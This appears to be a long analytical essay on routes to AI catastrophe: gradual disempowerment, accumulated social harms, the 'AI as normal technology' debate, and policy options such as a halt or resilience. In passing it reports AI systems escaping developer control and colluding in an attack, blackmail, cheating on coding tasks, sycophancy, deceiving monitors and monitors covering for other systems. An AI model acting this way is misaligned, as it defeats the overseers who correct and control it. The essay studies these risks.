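Some governments, including democracies, have already misused surveillance. Kasirzadeh cites a phone-hacking campaign against opposition politicians in Greece and the use of Pegasus spyware against activists in Poland. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make surveillance far more extensive and accurate, and perhaps to let governments predict protests and break them up before they have any effect. But no government has yet replaced its army or police with machines, so anyone planning a coup still has to win over many people who could refuse or reveal the plan.

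A regime of this kind that never ended might be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. Dictators die, and their successors have often changed course, but an automated security force could in principle keep enforcing the same rules indefinitely.

### How small harms could add up

Kasirzadeh argues that people are wrong to treat existential risks and ordinary social harms as separate subjects. Her accumulative hypothesis is that individually survivable harms add up until society is too weak to absorb a shock. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the combined effect may be irreversible.

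She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers can get into homes through mirrors and refrigerators, and pervasive surveillance discourages people from speaking freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Rival blocs led by the United States and China have built separate financial and technological systems.

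Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable, crash. People riot, and distrust created by years of fake media hampers efforts to restore order. Governments are all too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

None of the earlier problems would destroy a civilisation, but each makes the others harder to deal with. In the example of the power grid, the banks and the hospitals, suppose that years of smaller harms raise each system's chance of failing in a crisis from 10% to 50%. The chance that all three fail, even if their failures are independent, rises 125-fold, from 0.1% to 12.5%.

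Several parts of the scenario already exist, including convincing deepfakes, spyware and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The economic part is less advanced. Bengio and colleagues found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence, but they did find signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Researchers haven't yet measured how such harms reinforce one another or where a tipping point might lie. Kasirzadeh acknowledges this and suggests computer simulations and early-warning signals as next steps.

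The weakest step in the argument is the last, from collapse to existential catastrophe. Civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. But a global crisis need not be permanent. Economies and supply chains recovered from COVID-19, partly because connections between countries also carry vaccines and expertise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that survivors wouldn't have to rebuild today's institutions to recover. A collapse would be existential only if they lost the capacity for any viable civilisation, and the 2040 story doesn't explain why they would.

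### Losing influence slowly

Kulveit and colleagues describe a decline that could happen without a sudden final event. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people's contributions. Voting and consumer choice matter too, but we may underestimate how much we benefit from being useful because we always have been.

Firms pay wages because they need workers, and people spend those wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what the economy produces. A firm that kept humans in charge would lose business to competitors that didn't.

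States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate people and to listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and often answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues fear that taxes on AI companies could have the same effect everywhere.

They extend the argument to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but one that AI systems could spread among themselves wouldn't need healthy human followers. They give Bing's "Sydney" persona as an early, mostly harmless example. Users shared its outbursts online, the posts became part of the training data of later models, and it was easy to get models from other companies to act the same way.

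Attempts to fix one part of society can weaken another. If the government supported everyone who lost their job to AI, people would have food and money, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Companies that profited from AI could also use their wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this in his 2019 essay "What failure looks like". In one of its two scenarios, society gets better at pursuing what it can easily measure while losing sight of what people really want. In the other, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises it, training spreads influence-seeking patterns while all the measurements still look good, until those patterns have captured the oversight itself. Kulveit and colleagues go further, claiming that people could lose control even if no AI tried to take it.

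### How long being needed would protect us

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, puts the idea into a simple bargaining model. It divides the world's resources between people and an AI that doesn't care about them at all. The AI is fully productive only if people get enough to keep their work and institutions going. A division that leaves people better off than before AI, and the AI better off than without us, exists only if

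**θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)**

Here *θ* is the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, *x̄* is the share of resources that keeps human work and institutions going, and *x_h* is the share that makes people as well off as they were before AI. To get our cooperation, the AI must leave us the larger of these two shares.

Suppose both shares are 10%. If the AI gives up slightly more than 10% of its full output, it keeps nearly 90%. This is a good deal if it could produce only 80% by itself, but not if it could produce 95%. The AI's overall power doesn't appear in the formula. A vastly superhuman AI that still needed human technicians would have a reason to give up some output in return for their work, whereas a much weaker one that needed nobody would not.

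Economic growth helps up to a point. In the model, if AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands, people need only a tenth of them to live as well as before. But as *θ* approaches 1, even a tiny share is worth more than human help. People would then need another kind of leverage, such as the ability to inflict damage. With *x_h* at 10%, the AI would have to lose more than 10% of its maximum output if relations broke down.

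Mohseni assumes that human leverage fades as AI improves, but it might persist if new kinds of work for people keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation. The model also treats AI systems as a party with its own interests. Mohseni points out that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. The same reasoning then applies to a small group of owners who no longer need anyone else.

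### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which its author calls very rough notes, mainly objects that Kulveit and colleagues never explain how the people at the top would lose control. If wages disappeared, the income would go to the human owners of the companies, chips and land, and governments could tax the AI economy heavily and distribute the proceeds. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries. If their AI systems were aligned, those systems would honestly warn them that they were about to lose everything, and a group that small could probably agree to stop.

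According to the notes, total human disempowerment without misalignment is perhaps a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That ratio is a guess, but it rests on a good objection, which is that it is hard to see why competition would force the winners to give up their gains.

According to the notes, the process could still leave most people powerless while a small elite kept its wealth and position, without anyone staging a coup. In the notes' most favourable reconstruction of the theory, even the elite might lose out. About 20 companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned but doesn't seek power. Customers prefer systems that flatter them and play down the risks, and many come to accept AI spending a growing share of the world's resources on its own projects. People who want honest advice can still buy it, but they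 are a shrinking minority. This version depends on AI staying moderately misaligned for years, which is doubtful, according to the notes, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment in the meantime.

A legal objection is that people will still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or require licences that let AI-run companies grow only if they have earned trust. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections could continue but matter less as politicians come to rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them. The comparison with oil states only partly supports this worry. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Established institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, though Norway still needs its citizens for almost everything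 else.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thinks corrigible AI, which people can correct and switch off, would solve the problem because each user could take back control. But a company might not want to unless its competitors did too, just as a fishing crew may keep fishing even though everyone would be better off if all the boats stopped. The disagreement is partly about whether better advice would make it easier to reach agreements that everyone could trust.

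Jedlička's broader criticism of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues is that they describe societies sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He somewhat overstates the case against Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries. But neither she nor Kulveit and colleagues say much about what hundreds of millions of unemployed voters would do, which could easily change the outcome.

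Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the transition safe. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect transformative AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers fear that a healthy bank will fail and make it fail by withdrawing their money. Fear of losing control to AI could likewise cause serious conflict before AI was able to take control.

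The slow pace is another reason for optimism. People could study the problem as it developed and use AI to help solve it, which might not be possible during a coup or a sudden takeover. But there may never be an obvious moment to act. Kulveit and colleagues expect growth and better public services to hide the loss of influence at first, and by the time most people were worse off, they might have little power left to object.

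### From catastrophe to extinction

Most of these scenarios would leave survivors. Among the deliberate attacks, engineered disease is the most plausible route to extinction, since RAND couldn't rule it out. A war like the one at the end of Kasirzadeh's story would make extinction more likely if governments used engineered pathogens when their health systems had already collapsed.

Gradual disempowerment could lead to extinction by making necessities unaffordable. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path in which capable AI spreads through the economy, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer buy what they need to survive. Kulveit and colleagues explain how this could happen in a rich world. Companies run by AI might outbid people for land and energy, and suppliers might stop producing food because other customers paid more.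 People might be unable to afford bread even if films and computer games were almost free.

A government could feed everyone with a very small part of what such an economy produced, so people who lost their jobs would starve only if they had also lost their political influence and nobody in power chose to help. Zvi Mowshowitz nevertheless considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome even if developers learn to align AI with its users, and he writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that humans are unlikely to survive it for long. The objection that sparing us would take very few resources is stronger here than it is for a hostile superintelligence, because at least some of the people who owned or governed these systems would probably still care whether others lived.

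## How the scenarios differ and what each calls for

Some of these catastrophes need an AI with aims of its own, while others need only careless or hostile people.

| | Doom scenario | Misuse | Accident or war | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts | A misaligned superintelligence | People who want to do harm and use AI as a tool | People who rely on faulty or hasty systems, without intending a disaster | Companies, governments and consumers following ordinary incentives |
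| Speed | Seconds to years, depending on the story | Hours for a cyberattack, months for a pandemic | Minutes to days | Years to decades |
| Likely warnings | Misbehaviour by weaker systems, though a capable AI might hide its goals | Failed or small attacks | Near misses and smaller breakdowns | Falling wages and political influence, which economic growth may hide |
| Chance of recovery | Almost none after a successful takeover | Good, unless a disease kills nearly everyone | Good after most accidents, much worse after a nuclear war | Good at first, but lower as people lose leverage |
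| Kind of evidence | Theory, laboratory tests and incidents involving much weaker systems | Trials of how much AI helps novices, and real cyberattacks | Past accidents and false alarms, mostly without advanced AI | Economic history, comparisons with oil states and early employment data |
| Main remedy | Not building superintelligence until its makers can give it safe goals | Model safeguards, secure software, and control of dangerous materials | Testing, backups and human control of weapons | Protecting people's income and political power |

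The most important difference is whether anything would try to stop people from repairing the damage. Faulty machines wouldn't, and although terrorists would, they are few and have limited skills. A superintelligence might foresee the repairs and prevent them, so backups, software patches and vaccines would help much less against it.

The scenarios also differ in when the danger begins. In the doom scenario, a company could put everyone at risk just by building and testing a system it never sells. The other scenarios depend mostly on what people do with AI. People who fear doom therefore want to control development, while those who fear the other scenarios usually care more about how people use AI and how well society can absorb the damage. Much of the disagreement about policy follows from this difference.

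Real events don't always fit one scenario. In the Hugging Face attack, AI agents escaped their developer's control, as in the doom scenario, but the damage resembled that of an ordinary security breach. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, notes that the immediate consequences were limited, but similar behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. Better security would have helped whether or not the agents' behaviour was an early sign of something deadlier.

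### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the fullest alternative to the doom view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argue that AI is a tool and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that it doesn't mean predictable either.

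Their first argument is that powerful technologies spread slowly. A new AI method has its full effect only after someone turns it into a product, people adopt the product, and firms and laws then change. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, largely because newer ones are harder to check. For example, the company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and one of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

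Organisations also take time to change. Electric dynamos barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and risks come from deployment, so their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

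Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that talk of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but they can alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to extend human power in the same way, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people with AI to help them.

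Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. They think people would lose control in two steps. Greater capability would first give AI systems more power, and the systems would then use that power against human interests. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can prevent the first step, so he thinks safety depends on the systems' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the first step, by limiting how much power AI systems get.

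This is more plausible if AI can't outwit the people who limit it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both predictions look more likely to fail than they did in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models now forecast better than the median member of the public and, if the trend continues, will match superforecasters by mid-2027. In a controlled study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents in most debates when it had personal information about the people it was debating. Neither result refutes the predictions yet, because matching superforecasters would not mean outperforming them, and changing someone's opinion is easier than persuading them to act against their own interests.

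Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI with methods that engineers already use elsewhere. Operators can give each system only the access it needs, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control. They don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because that would either waste the benefits of automation or lead the person to approve actions without scrutiny.

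Narayanan and Kapoor think markets and regulators will usually reward safety. Waymo, a cautious self-driving car company, pulled ahead of Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But social media companies faced much less pressure to be safe, because it is hard to prove that a particular product caused a particular harm. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument offers little reassurance about automated escalation.

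Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They argue that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. This is a good reply to stories about an AI that misunderstands its instructions, but a weaker reply to stories about an AI that understands them and behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call that kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", because developers can look inside the system and use other AI to catch it. Nobody has shown that these methods would work on an AI much more capable than its overseers.

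### Resilience, and the danger of drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, preparing to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict exactly. For example, they would improve email filters and browser security to protect against AI-written phishing emails, since a model writing a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from fraud. They would control dangerous materials and equipment to protect against bioterrorism, which also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

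They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means restricting who can get powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They think such restrictions would be hard to enforce because the knowledge is widespread and training costs keep falling. They also fear that restrictions would cause three harms. Many products would depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the most advanced systems. Defenders might lose access to AI that finds weaknesses in their software, while determined attackers trained their own.

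They admit that their policy has the opposite weakness. Releasing open models, encouraging competition and dividing authority among several regulators would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

Kasirzadeh's slow catastrophe is closer to their own concerns, but they don't think it needs cyberattackers or is likely to be existential. They worry more that companies and governments will use AI in their own interests, increasing inequality and weakening democracy, as past technologies sometimes did.

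### The AI Futures Project replies

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, answers six of these claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It first argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

It is hard to tell from these figures how heavily people rely on AI, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor looked at working hours. The project has a better argument, which is that the users who matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use their own latest models immediately, without having to wait for a regulator as a hospital would. The Hugging Face attack supports this point. It came out of an internal test, so slow adoption elsewhere did nothing to prevent it.

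The project then disputes the supposed limits on how fast AI can progress. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can be dangerous. The project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay reflects how much data current AI needs, which could change. A commenter objects that new drivers may be adapting abilities that evolution gave them, not just learning efficiently from a few examples. This objection weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that AI will always learn slowly.

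The project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about superintelligence to a satirical paper "proving" that no machine could be larger than a human, because size has several dimensions and no precise definition. It may be unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. The project also sees no reason why the best human performance should be the highest possible. Forecasting improved when researchers identified superforecasters, and again when they combined many people's predictions. However, the same commenter notes that human abilities have tended to improve by smaller and smaller amounts, which doesn't suggest runaway growth.

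The project agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable for control while AI is close to the human level, but doubts that they will remain enough. A good password protects most people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined intelligence agency. Spy agencies themselves don't rely on computer security alone, and also work hard to make sure their agents are loyal. The disagreement about control therefore depends mostly on how capable AI becomes.

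The project thinks it is a mistake to set some risks aside as "speculative". Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if further research might show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers briefly thought had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, which they contrast with nuclear war. The project replies that skilled forecasters have disagreed tenfold about the annual risk of dying in a nuclear war, so that risk has no objective probability either. In early March 2020, some people thought a global COVID pandemic was too speculative to worry about. The erosion of social trust, which Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, can't be modeled precisely either.

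Finally, the project objects to putting off preparation for more advanced AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for it to planning for electricity at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. The project guesses from this that they expect it to be 50 to 100 years away, though they have given no date. The project argues that early action can be worthwhile even then, since people now wish doctors had prescribed antibiotics more carefully decades ago. This criticism is only partly fair, because Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to prepare now in ways that would help in any future. They reject preparations that would do serious harm if superintelligence never arrives.

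The project still describes them as "maybe 75% allies". *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) helps explain how both descriptions can be true by separating the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Both groups expect AI to become much more capable and to transform society. They disagree about whether this will take years or decades, and about whether AI will eventually leave even well-equipped humans far behind.

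### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since the incidents

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment. They offer a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community.

The incidents give some support to both sides. Better monitoring might have caught the agents sooner, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies should invest in ordinary control. But the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions. If a company with strong reasons to protect itself can't control its current systems, we can't assume that companies will control more capable ones.

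Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that AI should count as normal technology "unless and until" there is a future discontinuity. He thinks recursive self-improvement might cause one, but that this hasn't happened. In a September post, he denies that Anthropic's automation figures show an intelligence explosion is close. He expects people to keep doing the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which would preserve a human bottleneck.

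Narayanan considers this bottleneck essential for keeping control. It could be destroyed by a closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people overseeing it at enough points. He thinks regulating such loops would be more important and practical than regulating computing power or superintelligence. In 2025 he and Kapoor thought regulators were generally right to concentrate on how people use AI, but this proposal would regulate what happens inside an AI company before outsiders have access to the product. The AI Futures Project also sees the greatest danger at that stage.

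### A halt, many partial measures, or resilience

MIRI wants to stop the race to superintelligence. Under the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose, countries would bring advanced AI chips into monitored facilities, ban research that makes AI more capable, and destroy illegal data centres if nothing else worked. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a single superintelligence would kill everyone, the treaty can't make exceptions for responsible companies or friendly governments. The research ban matters because better algorithms would let people build dangerous AI with fewer chips, and a smaller number of chips is harder to detect.

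The same trend is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor think enforcement would fail or become increasingly oppressive. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, in Persuasion, raises another objection, that a ban could deprive humanity of tools against other threats. AI that could help design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against it. The loss would be smaller if the treaty allowed AI built for one narrow purpose, but inspectors would then have to distinguish such systems from the early stages of a general one.

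William MacAskill prefers what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. He thinks the risk of takeover is high enough to justify a great deal of effort, but not so high that only a halt could help. He would pursue many technical and political measures at once, starting with the easy ones and including ways to slow an intelligence explosion. No single measure would have to succeed completely for the plan to work.

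Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%, and five independent measures each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. Together they would reduce it to

**20% × 0.9⁵ ≈ 11.8%**

This is a large improvement for five modest measures, but if the initial risk were 95%, they would leave it at about 56%. One critic similarly told MacAskill that his easier wins probably wouldn't bring the risk below 50%. The calculation also assumes that the measures fail independently, but an AI clever enough to deceive its monitors might defeat several measures in the same way.

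MacAskill also worries about the effects of campaigning for a halt. He describes a conversation with someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but thought the field just wanted to stop AI, which they considered foolish and hopeless. People who believe that only a halt can save them may give up if they think governments will never agree to one. These are reasons to be careful about how to promote a halt, but they don't show that a halt is unnecessary.

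Resilience requires much less of governments, but they have still neglected it. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Downes, an education writer who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three features of "extraordinary" interventions, which tend to act on anticipated harms, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal government. MIRI's halt would have the first two features but not necessarily the third, since legislatures could debate and ratify a treaty in the usual way.

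MIRI would also reject a general rule of waiting for harm before acting, since nobody could respond after extinction. Resilience is a sensible response to failures that people survive. Strong power grids and well-stocked hospitals would give an early, weak AI fewer opportunities, but they would not stop a superintelligence that could defeat human defences in general.

### Where the remedies conflict

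Centralising AI development is the clearest example of a remedy that could make another danger worse. A single international or government project would be easier to inspect, and it wouldn't have to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of rivals. But whoever ran it might be able to use its AI to seize power, and there would be fewer competing models to counter a stolen or faulty one. MacAskill fears that the doom argument could lead people to centralise development despite these risks.

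Suppose centralisation would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by two fifths but raise the risk that a small group seizes power from 3% to 9%. If we treat the two outcomes as equally bad and assume that only one can happen, the totals are:

| Initial risk of AI takeover | Total risk without centralisation | Total risk with centralisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% + 3% = 23% | 12% + 9% = 21% |
| 5% | 5% + 3% = 8% | 3% + 9% = 12% |

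Centralisation has the same effects in both cases, but it helps in the first and does harm in the second. The numbers are invented, but they show how people who agree about a policy's effects can still disagree about whether to adopt it. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a human dictatorship would accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

A halt is different from centralisation, though critics sometimes treat them as the same. If a halt applied to everyone, no company or country would get a superintelligence it could use to dominate the rest. The AI Futures Project argues that limits on the leading companies, or a treaty between America and China, could reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies unrestricted. A halt could still create a dangerous concentration of power if the governments enforcing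 it exempted their own secret projects or kept their emergency powers after the emergency ended.

Open models create a similar conflict. They spread power more widely and let defenders study and repair AI systems, but their developers can't recall them if they prove dangerous. The best policy may depend on what the model can do. Publishing a model that helps programmers find bugs could make society safer, but if a model could design a pandemic pathogen or escape human control, there would be very little chance to correct the mistake of publishing it.

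The programmes also differ on timing. MIRI wants AI development to stop as soon as possible. MacAskill wants to slow the intelligence explosion, but he leans weakly towards somewhat faster progress now. An explosion that began earlier would have fewer chips, so it might unfold more slowly and give the public more time to react. He says he often changes his mind about this. Faster progress now is risky because it would also bring the dangerous period closer, before anyone knows how to make such systems safe.

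### Measures that serve several purposes

All three programmes need governments to know what AI companies are doing. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the AI Futures Project recommends much the same. An incident report could reveal a cyberattack, a dangerous accident or an early attempt by an AI to escape, and investigators wouldn't need to agree beforehand on which was most likely.

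Governments also need people who can understand the reports. *Radical Optionality* argues for building institutions useful in a broad range of scenarios. Its premises are that AI might bring changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution within ten years, and that nobody knows what such systems could do. A government with its own experts could enforce ordinary safety rules if AI turned out to be a normal technology, and would be better prepared to negotiate or verify a halt if it didn't.

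Secure computer systems would help in at least three of the scenarios. They would make cyberattacks harder, stop some accidents from spreading and deprive an escaped AI of computers to run on. Tracking advanced chips has narrower support. MIRI's treaty depends on it, and MacAskill likes it because it would give society more options later, but Narayanan and Kapoor think monitoring data centres will become impractical as training gets cheaper.

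Rules on closed-loop self-improvement could attract a wider coalition. They fit Narayanan's latest proposal and MacAskill's wish to slow an intelligence explosion, and MIRI could see them as a first step. OpenAI has also said, in a statement Narayanan welcomed, that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely. Regulators would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough. A company could have someone approve every change without understanding any of them, so an effective rule would have to give inspectors access to the research process and the authority to stop it.

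## Objections to the doom argument as a whole

Some critics see no point in weighing the premises one at a time, because they reject the kind of reasoning behind all of them. They say that nothing could refute it, that it relies on a confused idea of intelligence, or that it belongs to a long line of failed prophecies.

### Could anything count against it?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is a November 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They founded Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI and hopes to automate most work, so they have a stake in the question. They ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory implies about the weaker systems that would come before a hostile superintelligence, since they say it would be unreasonable to ask for the superintelligence itself as evidence. If the theory implies nothing about those weaker systems, they argue,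 nobody can test it before the predicted catastrophe, and its credibility must rest on something other than evidence.

Barnett and his co-founders think the theory naturally implies that people should sometimes catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, because training would have given those systems alien goals. Millions of people use AI every day in situations that never appeared in its training data, often giving it new tools, yet they rarely if ever catch such plots. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly. Barnett and his co-founders compare this suspicion to suspecting that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office wants to poison everyone, which is possible but implausible without specific evidence.

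We trust the colleague partly because we know people rarely poison each other, and because nobody selected the colleague for seeming generous. Developers, however, select models for seeming friendly, so their friendly behaviour is little evidence either way about their goals. Anyone who thinks hidden hostility is likely still needs another reason, and Barnett and his co-founders are right to ask for it.

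Mechanize also objects that Yudkowsky and Soares do treat an AI's behaviour as evidence when it is bad. The book's online supplement lists six examples, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The supplement presents these as just what a theory of "alien drives" would predict. Mechanize replies that all of this behaviour is rare and recognisably human.

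S.K., who answered the essay point by point on LessWrong, thinks some of it is stranger than that. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit. Grok's outburst followed an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, which few people would take as a reason to imitate Hitler. S.K. adds that human drives wouldn't be reassuring anyway, since ordinary people have supported genocide. That seems right. Models learn from human writing, so almost anything they do wrong will resemble something a person has done. Whether the behaviour gets better or worse as models improve matters more than whether we call it alien.

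Yudkowsky himself explained in a 2007 blog post why a theory can't gain from bad behaviour without risking anything from good behaviour. If *T* is a theory and *E* is some possible observation, then

**P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E)**

Someone's current confidence in the doom theory must equal the average of the confidence they would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose they are 50% sure of the theory and think serious scheming has a 60% chance of appearing within a year if the theory is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Seeing scheming should raise their confidence to 75%, and not seeing it should lower their confidence to about 33%. If a year without scheming would not make them less confident, a year with it should not make them more confident.

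So the theory is falsifiable in principle. It is fairer to object that its defenders have seldom said in advance how likely they think such observations are. Barnett and his co-founders write that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to anticipate language models, or to predict that AI so good at language would be so easy to make friendly. Each time, Yudkowsky and Soares said afterwards that their theory had always allowed for it.

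S.K. explains the absence of takeover plots by pointing out that no known model could survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. Harms has said much the same. This is a coherent prediction, but it postpones the main test until models are dangerous. An engineer who warns that a bridge will collapse under twice its present load faces a similar problem, but can test a sample of the steel in a laboratory.

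Mechanize expects a long middle period in which something similar will be possible with AI. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and the essay argues that AI systems will have similar power during this period, resisting control in some circumstances but not in others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face eight months after the essay had arguably reached that stage. Their collusion makes it harder to say that people rarely catch AI working against them. But the agents were mostly trying to understand a scoring system, and the essay had named reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed measure of success, as one of the most plausible future risks, so both sides could say they had expected something like the attack.

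Results that the two sides expect to differ would be more useful. Several could come well before any AI was able to kill everyone:

| What to watch | Evidence against the doom theory | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour as models improve | It becomes rarer and milder even as models get more freedom | It becomes rarer in tests but not in ordinary use |
| Goals that researchers secretly plant in a model | Other researchers keep finding them, even in larger models | Other researchers miss them more often as models grow |
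| Real chances to take money, computing power or access | Models leave them alone when nobody seems to be watching | Models take them more often as their chances of success rise |
| AI systems that monitor other AI systems | Monitors report misconduct reliably | Monitors cover for the systems they watch |

These tests concern the premises about training and control. They can't show directly what an AI would do once it could win, but people who expect good results in every row and people who expect bad ones could record their probabilities now.

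The essay's harshest comparison is with theology. It accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of reasoning at length about ultrapowerful beings that don't exist, using unclear allegories, to reach a conclusion about the end of the world. S.K. concedes that Yudkowsky's love of metaphor damages the case, but summarises each chapter's argument without the metaphors. MIRI's *The Problem* also sets out the premises plainly, so the criticism applies more to the book's style than to its argument.

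### A quantity that can keep growing?

Pinker made a similar complaint in 2023 (Marginal Revolution, *Steven Pinker on existential risk*). He accused people worried about AI of starting with a couple of assumptions and adding one dubious assumption after another in a long chain of abstract reasoning. In September 2026 Scott Alexander, frustrated by Pinker's posts on social media, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), arguing that debates with an audience vote reward quips and dominance rather than truth. He still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser that uses our bodies as raw material. Alexander soon answered with an open letter, and Pinker replied at much greater length in November.

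Pinker first objects that believers in doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that increases from animals to dull humans, clever humans, and an omniscient superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

Alexander replies that his argument needs only the ordinary sense of "intelligent", in which GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 and a later model will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but says nobody has given a compelling reason for it to stop just below the human level. AI's abilities are uneven, so it will be better than people at some tasks while it is still worse at others. If it keeps improving, it should eventually surpass people even at the tasks it does worst.

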